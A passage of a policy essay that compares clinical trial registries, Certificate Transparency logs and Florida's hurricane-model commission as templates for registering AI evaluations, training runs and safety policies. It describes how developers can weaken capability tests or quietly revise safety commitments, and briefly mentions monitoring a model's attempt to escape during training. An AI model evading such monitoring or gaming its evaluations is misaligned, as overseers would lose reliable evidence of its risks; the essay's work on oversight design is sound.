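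This was a powerful threat to academics, whose careers depend on publication. It was also easy to carry out, because an editor only had to look up a registration number and a date, and a team that had missed the deadline could not meet it later. But the threat did not work on companies that were happy to leave bad results unpublished, and those missing results were the original problem.

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires the sponsor, normally the organisation that initiates the trial, to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome, whether or not a journal publishes them. Lawyers and researchers disagreed for a decade about which trials the Act covered. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled most of the disagreement and allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, to fine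 sponsors more than $10,000 a day. A federal court ruling in February 2020 extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, according to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*.

On paper, the law is much stronger than the journals' policy, but it applies to fewer trials. It leaves out early safety trials, behavioural studies and purely observational research. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) reports an FDA estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of the studies on the register that began between 2017 and 2023.

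Researchers also seem to obey the journals more readily than the regulator. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance but had posted results on a registry for only 46%. The comparison is imperfect because the law did not cover all these trials, but the gap would fit with people responding more to an editor who will certainly check than to a regulator who probably won't.

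### Fewer good results, and some doubt about why

The most striking evidence for registration comes from large heart trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), each costing more than $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. This fall is very unlikely to be due to chance.

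Registration is a plausible explanation. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the 25 later trials also found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome, so researchers could have reported almost half of them as successes if they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results. Kaplan and Irvin looked at several rival explanations. For example, later trials were no more likely to compare the drug with an existing treatment instead of a placebo, so the test was no harder in that respect.

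The comparison can't prove that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin say themselves. Every trial after 2000 was registered and no earlier one was, so anything else that changed around that time could have produced the same pattern. Ordinary heart care was improving, which leaves less for a new drug to add, and the NHLBI had become much more involved in designing the trials it funded.

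A further difficulty is that they counted a trial as registered if it was on the register before publication, but 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Researchers must have registered many of these well after the work began, possibly when they already had some data. Registration therefore constrained those trials much less than a plan published before the first patient enrolled would have.

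The 8% may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Registration probably accounts for part of the fall in positive results among heart trials, but nobody can say how much.

COMPare is better evidence about what registration does and doesn't prevent. For every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015, Goldacre's team compared the article with the earlier protocol or registry entry. Of 67 trials, 58 had dropped planned outcomes, swapped them or added new ones without saying so. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without identifying them as new.

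The reporting guidelines that all five journals endorsed allow researchers to change an outcome if they declare and explain the change, so COMPare counted only undeclared changes. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all the letters they received.

The team did not judge whether the changes made treatments look better than they were, so the 58 cases do not necessarily involve misleading conclusions. But the registry had made the discrepancies fairly easy to find, in one to seven hours per trial, and the journals that had insisted on registration were not using it. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) found a similar problem with results. In 74% of the late-stage trials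 it took from high-impact journals, the article and the registry disagreed on at least one point.

### A regulator that prefers reminders

*Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) was the first full check of compliance with the 2017 rule. It used the whole register to identify 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of these trials and, counting late submissions, for 64%, which left 1,523 without results. Companies did better than universities, and trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% on time.

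They estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by then, but they found no record of any fine or other enforcement under the rule. An FDA official had told them that the agency wanted "voluntary compliance" without legal action.

They could do this without the regulator's help because the register is public and the law holds sponsors to the dates they enter there. A charitable foundation paid for the work. The same Oxford group built a public tracker of overdue trials, the Bennett Institute's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, and was still updating it in November 2026.

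Enforcement has since become more visible but not much harsher. After a campaign group petitioned it, the FDA agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to start imposing fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. By April 2026, the agency had issued 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*. The FDA sent noncompliance letters to two more companies in October, Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

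In March 2026 the agency also sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The FDA said that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law still had no results on the register. The share was 36% in 2019, so reporting may have improved a little, though the two counts used different methods.

Califf and colleagues, writing from inside the FDA, defend the gentle approach. They say the notices work very well on those who receive them, companies improve every year, and the agency must gather evidence that the law covers a trial before acting. But if the notices are so effective, that is a good reason to send many more of them.

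### Registering an AI evaluation

AI developers have at least as much freedom to choose among results. Suppose a company tests whether its model can break into computer networks, and plans to add safeguards if the model succeeds on half the tasks or more. On each attempt at a task, the model has a 10% chance of success. If it gets one attempt per task, it scores about 10% and the company can release it as it is. If it gets ten independent attempts, it solves

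$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 65\%$$

of the tasks, and the company has to act. If the company runs the test both ways and then decides which version was the real one, the pass mark means nothing.

A registered evaluation would fix these choices beforehand. The entry would give the model version, the tools the model can use, the number of attempts, the scoring method, the pass mark and what the company will do if the model crosses it. Good risk management already requires most of this thinking. Ziosi and colleagues explain that organisations are supposed to decide how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage, before they analyse anything. The company would also have to account for every test it registered, so it could not quietly drop the ones that went badly.

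The company could keep the questions secret and publish only a digital fingerprint of the file containing them, then show the file to an inspector later. The fingerprint is a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a question. Deciding how much of a test to reveal in advance is harder, because people train for tests they know, as the Federal Reserve has found with banks.

Registration is less useful for AI risk assessment than for medicine, because drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, whereas a developer testing for danger usually hopes to find nothing. The easiest way to find nothing is to run a weak test, such as one that allows the model a single attempt at each task. Registration does not prevent this, because the developer can register the weak test from the start. It would still let outsiders object to the design before anyone knew the result, when it is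 harder to claim that they object only because they dislike it.

### Registering a training run

The EU already has a small part of a register for training. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 computing operations in training, or of learning that it will reach them. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's. Companies plan their use of computing power well ahead, so they will often know before the run is finished that they will reach it. But the notice goes to the Commission rather than the public, and the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold. It doesn't have to state what abilities it expects or what result would make it stop, whereas a clinical trial's registration lists the outcomes to be measured.

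Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has more of the missing content, because it sets out in advance what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

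This was not misreporting by COMPare's standard, since Anthropic published the new version openly. There is also a reasonable argument for the change. As in Dalrymple's game between rivals, a developer that holds back alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge to pause has value only when pausing would set the company back, which is also when the company has the strongest motive to rewrite the pledge. A register would have preserved the old text, the date and the stated reason, but it would not have prevented the change. It could go a little further by requiring each training run to follow the policy in force when it began, so that a company could loosen its rules only for later models.

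In September 2026, OpenAI published a post on safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case written before training has to rely partly on forecasts, such as how capable the model will be halfway through or whether the company's monitoring would notice an attempt to escape. Those forecasts are worth registering because they may prove wrong. If the case assumes that the model will not be able to break into networks by the halfway point, and it can, the argument for continuing no longer holds, and anyone with access to the registry entry can see that. A post on a company's own website does not allow the same check, because the company decides which arguments to publish and when.

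A trial's protocol is meant to stay largely fixed from the first patient to the last, whereas engineers change a training run while it is under way. They alter the mix of data, return to an earlier copy of the model when something breaks, and add unplanned stages. If a registry treated every such change as a breach, it would record so many trivial breaches that nobody would notice a serious one. It would be more sensible for developers to register only a few fixed points, perhaps each doubling of the computing power used, along with the tests due at each point and the results that would require a halt. The developer could file the entry confidentially and publish it with the model. ClinicalTrials.gov similarly lets companies delay reporting results for products that are not yet approved.

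The ethics board would be harder to replace. Before a trial enrols anyone, an independent board has to agree that the risk to participants is acceptable, so someone other than the researchers has approved most of the trials in the register. No such board approves training runs, so a developer could register a reckless plan as easily as a careful one.

An AI registry would have far fewer entries to check than a clinical trial registry. ClinicalTrials.gov holds more than 500,000 studies, while only a few companies train frontier models, so a small office could read every entry and compare it with what happened. The registry would also need an equivalent of journals' refusal to publish unregistered trials. Government departments and other large customers could refuse to buy a model unless the developer had registered its tests in advance, which they could check about as quickly as a journal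 editor can. This would not affect models that a company uses only internally, so a regulator would have to impose penalties for those, and be more willing to do so than the FDA has been.

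## Certificate Transparency: a public log that exposes hidden changes

Internet engineers built Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Outsiders can detect when a log's operator deletes or alters an entry, so the logs require much less trust than ClinicalTrials.gov, whose readers have to rely on its operator not to rewrite old entries. The system grew out of a 2011 break-in at a Dutch company.

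### The DigiNotar breach

When somebody opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site sends a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority vouches that the holder of a particular secret key controls that web address. Each browser or operating system has a list of trusted authorities, called a root store.

Any authority on the list can vouch for any site. If a bank buys its certificate from a careful authority and a careless one issues another in the bank's name, browsers will accept both. In 2011 the bank had no reliable way to find out that the second certificate existed.

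In June 2011, intruders broke into the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves certificates for other people's sites. DigiNotar revoked some of them but kept the breach secret, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). The breach became public weeks later because someone in Iran saw a certificate warning while trying to log in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum. Investigators at Fox-IT found that attackers had by then been using a false Google certificate for weeks against about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The attackers could probably read the victims' email and collect their passwords.

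SANS Internet Storm Center's *DigiNotar audit* reported that parts of DigiNotar's records had been wiped, so the company did not know which certificates it had issued. Investigators listed 531 false certificates but could not be sure they had found them all. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *DigiNotar (2011)*, software makers therefore blocked every certificate DigiNotar had ever issued, and the company went bankrupt.

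### How the log works

Certificate Transparency makes certificate authorities publish the certificates they issue. An authority sends each certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp promising to add it within a fixed period. Many browsers now refuse a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. An attacker who takes over an authority and issues a false certificate must therefore log it, where the victim may see it, or those browsers will reject it.

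This would achieve little if the operator could quietly remove an entry. Hashes, the digital fingerprints that could also seal the questions of an AI test, protect against such removals. A hash function *h* turns a file of any length into a code, here 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

Suppose a log holds four certificates, A, B, C and D. The operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs, and then hashes the two pairs together. This gives a single code for the whole log, called the root, which the operator signs and publishes:

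$$R_4 = h\big(h(h(A),h(B)),\; h(h(C),h(D))\big).$$

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only $h(D)$ and the combined hash of A and B. Anyone who has C can hash it, combine that hash with the two supplied and check whether the result is $R_4$.

Now suppose four more certificates arrive, with a combined hash of $N$. The new root is

$$R_8 = h(R_4, N).$$

Anyone who kept $R_4$ can ask for $N$ and check that the two produce $R_8$. If the operator had changed or deleted A in the meantime, they wouldn't. (The check takes a few more hashes when the numbers are less tidy, but works in the same way.)

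Engineers call this structure a Merkle tree, and its great practical advantage is that the proofs are tiny. Each time the log doubles in size, the proof that an entry is present grows by one hash. A billion entries need about 30 doublings, so the proof takes

$$30 \times 32 = 960 \text{ bytes},$$

which is shorter than most emails.

### Different histories for different people

These checks show that a history is consistent with itself, but a dishonest operator could keep two histories that both pass. It could show the victim's browser the one that includes a false certificate and show everybody else the one that leaves it out.

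People can defend against this by exchanging the roots they have received, which engineers call "gossip", and comparing them. If two signed roots do not belong to the same history, no proof can connect them, and the operator's signature is on both. Laurie, an engineer who led the writing of the standard, explains in a later draft that this comparison removes the need to trust logs blindly. Another method uses witnesses, outside organisations that countersign a root only if it extends the last one they saw.

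Both methods depend on people making the comparison. If an attacker controls a victim's whole internet connection, the victim may never see anyone else's root. Requiring two logs helps, because the attacker then needs two operators to cheat in the same way.

### What the logs exposed at Symantec

In January 2015, Google's Chrome browser began requiring certificates to be logged, at first only "extended validation" certificates, which are supposed to involve stricter identity checks. That September, according to SecurityWeek, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by an authority owned by the security company Symantec.

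Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and after investigating it admitted to 23 test certificates for the sites of five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera. Writing for Google in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Sleevi (2015) said his team had found several more with only the logs "and a few minutes of work". The logs let outsiders correct Symantec's account almost at once, whereas DigiNotar could not work out which certificates it had issued even with access to its own servers.

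Google blocked the google.com certificate in Chrome, and Opera blocked the certificates for its own site. Google then pressed Symantec into a costly audit. In March 2017, after what Boing Boing (2017) described as an 18-month critique, Google announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting Symantec's existing certificates. Symantec conceded in its report on the incident that logging could be effective when domain owners monitored the logs.

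The case is strong evidence that logs expose careless authorities, but much weaker evidence that they stop attacks. Opera's *Misissued certificates* reports Symantec's assurance that the secret keys never left its testing lab, and Opera did not think its users had been at risk. Attackers who give up because of the logs leave no record, so nobody can say how many attacks like the one on DigiNotar the logs have prevented.

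### Eighteen months in plain sight

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority, Fina, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All 12 were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not learn of them until September 2025.

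Cloudflare missed the unauthorized certificates even though it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns its customers about suspicious certificates. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (Cloudflare, 2025) gives three reasons. First, the monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Second, Cloudflare had too many certificates of its own for staff to review the alerts by hand, and it had not built good enough filters. Third, because of the volume of alerts, it had not turned them on for every address.

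Outsiders noticed instead. Two of them sent private reports, which Cloudflare's staff misjudged. The company reacted only when it saw *Incident Report*, which Zhang (2025) posted publicly on a Mozilla mailing list. Microsoft started blocking the certificates about ten and a half hours later, and Fina had revoked all of them by the next morning.

Cloudflare called the discovery lucky. Unlike browsers, most of the software that looks up addresses doesn't require logging, so Fina didn't have to log the certificates. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. But an attacker with the same certificates could have had 18 months to misuse them. Because the certificates were logged, finding them took only a search for one address, but someone still had to run that search.

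### Browser makers as private enforcers

A log provides no means of punishing anyone. According to Laurie, a site's owner can ask the certificate authority to revoke a bad certificate, or ask "maintainers of trust anchor lists" to remove the authority. In practice these maintainers are mainly Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft. Browser makers also decide which logs their browsers accept. When Google found a fault in a log run by Symantec, Symantec fixed it and explained itself in a public forum on Chrome's logging policy (Andrews, 2015, *2015-11-05 Symantec Log Bug Report*).

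This private power works without a treaty because a certificate that browsers reject is almost useless. Authorities all over the world therefore have to meet the browsers' conditions, whatever their own governments require. The threat is also credible because a browser maker only has to ship an update to carry it out, whereas the US drug regulator has to build a legal case before it can fine anyone for missing trial results. According to Cloudflare, Chrome and Mozilla used this power again when concerns about another authority, Entrust, led them to stop trusting certificates it issued after November 2024.

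The evidence in these disputes is also unusually open, which makes the accusations easier to check than those of most regulators. Google gave its findings about Symantec to the other companies that maintain root stores so that they could check the findings independently.

But nobody elected the browser makers. In the Symantec case, Google owned the website named in the false certificate, investigated the offence and set the penalty. A certificate authority that thinks it has been treated unfairly cannot appeal inside the system. The penalty also affects websites that bought their certificates in good faith and have to replace them.

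Having several root stores limits any one company's power but makes protection uneven. Chrome, Apple, Android and Mozilla did not trust Fina by default, while Microsoft did, so users' risk depended on whose software they used.

By the usual tests of legitimacy, browser makers do badly on participation, fairly well on procedure and very well on results. That seems good enough for deciding which certificates a browser accepts, especially since unhappy users can switch browsers. Deciding which AI models a company may release would require more legitimacy, because many of the people at risk are not the company's customers and cannot opt out.

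### Sealing an AI record now and opening it later

A public log would make a sealed AI test plan easier to trust. If the developer logs the plan's hash, an auditor who receives the file six months later can confirm that it existed on the logged date and has not changed since. The hash does not reveal the plan's contents to rivals.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. When the file is short, the developer has to add a long random number before hashing it. Otherwise, if the file contained only "the model passed" or "the model failed", anyone could hash both phrases and see which one matches. The same method would work for an incident report describing an unfixed security hole.

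Anthropic already does something close to this. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, but gave access to only about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Everyone else had to take Anthropic's claims largely on trust, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, therefore published hashes of 15 documents and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the problem to the software's maintainers.

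By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger held 7,349 such hashes, and the company reveals more about each finding as its disclosure proceeds (Anthropic, 2026). If it withdraws an entry, the hash stays on the page with a label. This is a real improvement on asking for trust, but the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A signed timestamp from an independent log would show when Anthropic made each commitment, at almost no cost.

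Evaluators can also commit to a test's answers in advance without revealing them. For *First Proof*, a test of whether AI can do research mathematics, 11 mathematicians published ten questions in February 2026 with encrypted answers that became readable about a week later, as Scientific American described. This prevented companies from training their models on the answers beforehand and the mathematicians from changing them after seeing the models' output.

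Hashes can also identify software. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on secret questions from MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. Google and MLCommons kept the model and questions secret from each other by sending them to a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even its owner can't read it. The chips sign a hash of the software they are running, and each side checks that it matches the hash of software it has already inspected before sending anything in.

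Trask and colleagues point out that the guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer collude. In this pilot, Google both provided the cloud service and owned the model, so the secrecy of the questions depended heavily on the chipmakers. The pilot also used a small, older model rather than one Google would most want to protect.

A similar check could show that the model a company sells is the one evaluators tested, which customers would otherwise find very hard to confirm. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed hashing the model's weights and code during the test and again after deployment. It estimated that this was one to four years away and said it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

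### Safety policies that change without notice

Published safety policies are the easiest AI documents to log because they contain no secrets, and they change more than readers may realise. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of 12 developers' safety frameworks and stored a hash of each. In nine cases, a company had replaced the file without giving it a new version label, and two of those replacements substantively changed a commitment.

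Zhu then compared eight pairs of consecutive versions with the companies' own explanations of what had changed. For 64% of the 392 material changes, the explanations weren't clear enough for a reader to know what had changed and in which direction. On a more lenient count, which accepts any mention of the general type of commitment, 30% of the changes went unmentioned. The companies were also more open about tightening commitments than loosening them. By the strict standard, they failed to disclose 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment and 70% of those that weakened one.

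In one example, Google DeepMind had defined a danger threshold partly by whether AI doubled the pace of research compared with 2020–2024. The new version dropped both the doubling and the dates, but the announcement described the thresholds as sharper.

The 30% is probably the more reliable figure. Zhu was the only human who classified the changes, and he used language models as a check. Their classifications often differed from his on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, but mostly matched his on which changes it had not mentioned at all.

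An append-only log of hashes would expose a silent replacement, since the new file would have a different hash, but it could not recover the old text. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn three earlier versions of a compliance document while still publishing a list of what had changed between them. A hash could prove that a saved copy was genuine, but it would not help if nobody had saved one. For public policies, the log should therefore hold the whole document.

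Other proposals would log what AI agents do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends an append-only ledger of agents' decisions so that investigators can trace harm to its source, and *Right to History* (2026) adapts the certificate logs to the same purpose. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a working system that issues receipts for decisions about what an AI may do, but presents it as local evidence only. Because the system has no gossip or witnesses, an operator could still show different histories to different people.

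### False entries and missing entries

A log proves that an entry existed and has not changed, but not that the entry is true. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". This matters less for certificates, because a website's owner knows whether it ordered one and can recognise a false entry. If a developer logs a report that its model could not help a novice make a pathogen, no outsider has similar knowledge to check the report against.

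Opening the file doesn't necessarily settle whether the claim in it is right, either. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company first thought its answer to one of the ten mathematics problems was probably right, but changed its mind after outside experts examined it. Safety claims are usually vaguer than mathematics, and hashing a vague claim doesn't make it more precise. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues that AI companies don't generally make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

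It may also be hard to find people to do the checking. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that researchers seldom study the detailed records of AI tests because doing so takes time and money and nobody holds them accountable for skipping it. Millions of website owners have an interest of their own in watching certificate logs for their sites' names. AI safety has no equivalent group, so someone would probably have to pay people to check the records.

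A log also cannot show that everything has been entered. Suppose a developer seals two plans for the same test. One requires new safeguards if the model succeeds on 30% of the tasks, and the other only at 70%. The model scores 50%, and the company opens the second plan. An append-only log helps here because the unopened entry is still visible and an auditor can demand to see its contents. But if the company never logged the stricter plan, or ran the test five times and logged only the best result, the log looks normal. In *First Proof*, OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems it had submitted the best of a few attempts, chosen by people. The encrypted answers did not prevent this selection.

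In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) calls for developers to publish hashes and let outsiders replay their tests, partly because outsiders cannot currently confirm that a test transcript is complete. Replaying would catch an invented result, but it would not reveal a test the developer had not disclosed.

Certificate Transparency largely avoids this problem because a false certificate is useless until someone presents it to a browser, which can reject it for not being in a log. An AI incident does harm whether or not anyone has logged it. Cloud companies that rent out AI models could partly enforce logging in the same way, by refusing any model whose developer had not logged a standard set of tests. That would not reveal the developer's other tests or internal incidents, and the cloud companies would have a worse conflict of interest than the browser makers had. Google, Microsoft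 and Amazon, which run the largest clouds, all build AI models themselves or own stakes in companies that do.

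## Florida's hurricane models: public review of private risk models

Florida has worked for three decades on how to check whether risk estimates are any good, a harder problem than using a public log to prove that nobody has altered them. Insurers there set prices with hurricane models whose makers keep much of their method secret, so the state created a commission to review the models in confidence. The state later paid universities to build a public model that regulators could compare with the private ones.

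### How a model turns storms into a price

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates thousands of possible disasters and estimates what each would cost an insurer. Most have four parts, according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2025). The hazard part generates storms of different sizes, strengths and paths, each with a probability. The exposure part records where the insured buildings stand and what their policies cover. The vulnerability part estimates how much damage a given wind would do to a given type of building, and the financial part calculates how much of the loss the insurer would pay.

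Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and its owner pays the first $8,000 of any damage. The hazard part gives a 4% chance each year of a moderate hurricane and a 1% chance of a severe one. The vulnerability part puts the damage at $40,000 and $240,000. The insurer would pay $32,000 or $232,000, so its expected annual loss is

$$0.04 \times 32{,}000 + 0.01 \times 232{,}000 = 3{,}600 \text{ dollars}.$$

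The insurer then adds its expenses, its profit and the cost of reinsurance, which is the insurance that insurers buy for themselves.

Before 1992, insurers mostly estimated hurricane risk from their own losses over the previous five to 25 years. If a severe hurricane has a 1% chance of striking each year, the chance of seeing none in 25 years is 78%. An insurer that had seen none might have estimated the expected loss on this house at $1,280, just over a third of the true figure.

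### Hurricane Andrew and the secret models

In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida and caused $20 billion in insured losses, the largest such loss until then. Eleven insurers became insolvent. The remaining insurers turned to private catastrophe models, whose estimates often implied that premiums had been too low.

Florida law says that insurance rates must be neither excessive nor inadequate, and a state regulator reviews them. But the modelling companies generally gave insurers the results without a full account of the assumptions, as OPPAGA, the legislature's research office, explained in *Steps Could Be Taken to Reduce the Public Hurricane Loss Projection Model's* (2011). If a company raised its estimate of the annual chance of a severe hurricane from 1% to 2%, the expected loss on the example house would rise to $5,920, and the regulator would not see why. Recent experience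 could not show whether the new estimate was right, because even if the true chance was 2%, 25 years would pass without a severe hurricane 60% of the time.

### The commission's review

The legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995. The Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025) gives it 12 unpaid members. They include the state's insurance consumer advocate, the head of emergency management, an actuary from the regulator, a structural engineer and academic experts in statistics, meteorology, computing and insurance finance. One seat is for an actuary who works for a large private insurer, but the modelling companies have no seat. Two members help run state bodies that use these models to set their own prices: Citizens, which insures people who can't find affordable cover elsewhere, and a fund that reimburses insurers for part of their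 hurricane losses. The fund also pays the commission's costs.

The commission publishes standards and must revise its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year. A modelling company answers detailed questionnaires about its method and submits results in a common format, including expected losses by ZIP code for different types of home. A professional team with experts in actuarial science, computer science, engineering, meteorology and statistics visits the company to examine the model. The review is fairly cheap. For the public model in 2010–11, the team's work and travel cost $83,513. If the commission is satisfied, it issues a letter of acceptability, and it publishes much of what the company submitted.

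Trade secrets stay out of the published version. The commission can discuss them in a closed session, but it must record the whole session. The recording is exempt from public-records law, so the public has to trust the members' judgement about the secret parts. It remains available if anyone with authority later needs to investigate.

An insurer that asks for a new rate must estimate its hurricane losses using methods or models the commission has accepted, and it may not adjust them to suit itself. The regulator still decides whether the final rate is reasonable. The commission can't fine anyone, but a modelling company can't sell a model for Florida rate filings unless the commission has accepted it, much as a certificate authority can't do business once browsers reject its certificates.

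The law covers only the models behind rate filings. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the modelling company RMS introduced a model of storms in the near future, and insurance premiums rose sharply. Florida regulators rejected it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Speaking of Catastrophe Modeling* (2007), but reinsurers can use any model they like, and primary insurers may pass the cost on to homeowners. St. John's *Florida Insurers rely on dubious storm model* reported that Karen Clark, the founder of a rival company, accused RMS of overselling software without enough scientific support. RMS has answered charges of faulty modelling by saying it provides "neutral and unbiased information on risk", according to Digital Insurance's *RMS reacts to charges of faulty cat models*.

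The appointment system has also proved fragile. The state's Chief Financial Officer appoints five of the 12 members, and their terms end when the officer's does. Florida had no Chief Financial Officer for several months in 2025, and The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025) reported that this left the commission five members short. Those seats were vacant in August 2026, according to the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2026), and they include the seats for experts in meteorology, statistics and computing. The professional team covers the same subjects, but its members only advise. The experts' terms on the commission should not depend on how long a politician stays in office.

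### A public model to check the private ones

Even with expert review, the regulator's staff had little to compare an insurer's chosen model with, so in 2000 the legislature authorised the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model. Florida International University led the work with other universities and government scientists, and the model came into use in 2006. It has to pass the commission's review like any other model.

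Building the first version took four years and cost $2.7 million, according to Insurance Journal (2006). Running and updating it cost about $724,000 in 2010–11, and the state paid most of that. Twelve private insurers paid $129,338 in fees, which covered only the work done for them. The legislature has recently spent more on improvements, $1.27 million for 2023–24 and $2.27 million for 2024–25. These sums are small compared with the $20 billion that one storm can cost insurers in the state.

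The Office of Insurance Regulation owns the public model and is its main user. Its staff compare the model's estimate with the one from the private model in an insurer's filing. They also use it to test whether insurers could survive a major hurricane and, after a hurricane, compare its estimates with actual losses. The state reimbursement fund uses it alongside private models, and Citizens must consider it when setting its rates for wind damage. According to UNDRR's *Loss modeling to drive insurance premiums determination*, the public model has sometimes led to lower rates and sometimes to higher ones.

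The universities publish the model's methods, assumptions, equations and algorithms, but withhold its source code "to ensure its integrity", according to the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Outsiders can dispute how the model treats roofs or wind speeds, but they can't run it themselves to look for programming errors. The public relies on the commission's reviewers to find those, as it does with the private models.

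In 2025 the public model gave the third-highest statewide losses of six models. That is reassuring to some extent, but it isn't evidence of accuracy, since all six could share a mistake. The universities' comparison with actual insurance claims is better evidence. It found a correlation of 0.965 between modelled and actual losses. Correlation alone can mislead here, because a model that exactly doubled every loss would score a perfect 1. A second measure, which does penalise that sort of error, came to 0.916, which is still high. (The universities describe 66 comparisons, but one of the statistical tests they report implies 76.)

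The model's weakest point is its funding. Its independence from insurers is valuable, but it depends on politicians for an appropriation every year. OPPAGA's 2011 review listed ending state support as an option, and the university that runs the model said it might then have to stop. In 2025 legislators considered transferring the model to a new centre at Florida State University. The centre would replace an earlier one that had stopped operating after the legislature cut off its money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the bill's sponsor, a Florida State graduate, did not explain what had prompted the proposal.

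### Accepted models that disagree

A letter of acceptability means that a model meets the commission's standards, not that its estimates are right. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield 2026) compared seven models that the commission had accepted. In 2021, the standard deviation of their estimates for an average ZIP code was 31% of the mean, or about $1,100 for a house with an average estimate of $3,600.

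All seven models used the same government record of Atlantic storms, which goes back to the 1850s. They disagreed because some companies gave less weight to older storms, which they thought less representative of the current climate, and because each company made its own assumptions about how wind damages buildings and what repairs would cost. A company's estimates can also change sharply when it revises its model. RMS's 2011 revision raised projected losses in inland Florida and lowered them slightly near the coast, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

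Insurers can gain from this by choosing which accepted model to file. Suppose the regulator lets them charge 25% more than the expected loss in that model. For the example house, an insurer that files the $3,600 estimate may charge $4,500, while one that files the $5,920 estimate may charge $7,400. An insurer that privately believes the lower estimate will still want to file the higher one if customers will pay the extra. The commission's ban on adjusting a model doesn't prevent this, because the insurer has only chosen between models.

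Heitfield also explains why a public model is useful. If the regulator bases the limit on its own model, which might give $4,200, no insurer can charge more than $5,250, whichever model it files. He thinks that in practice Florida's regulator probably relies partly on the public model and partly on the insurers' choices.

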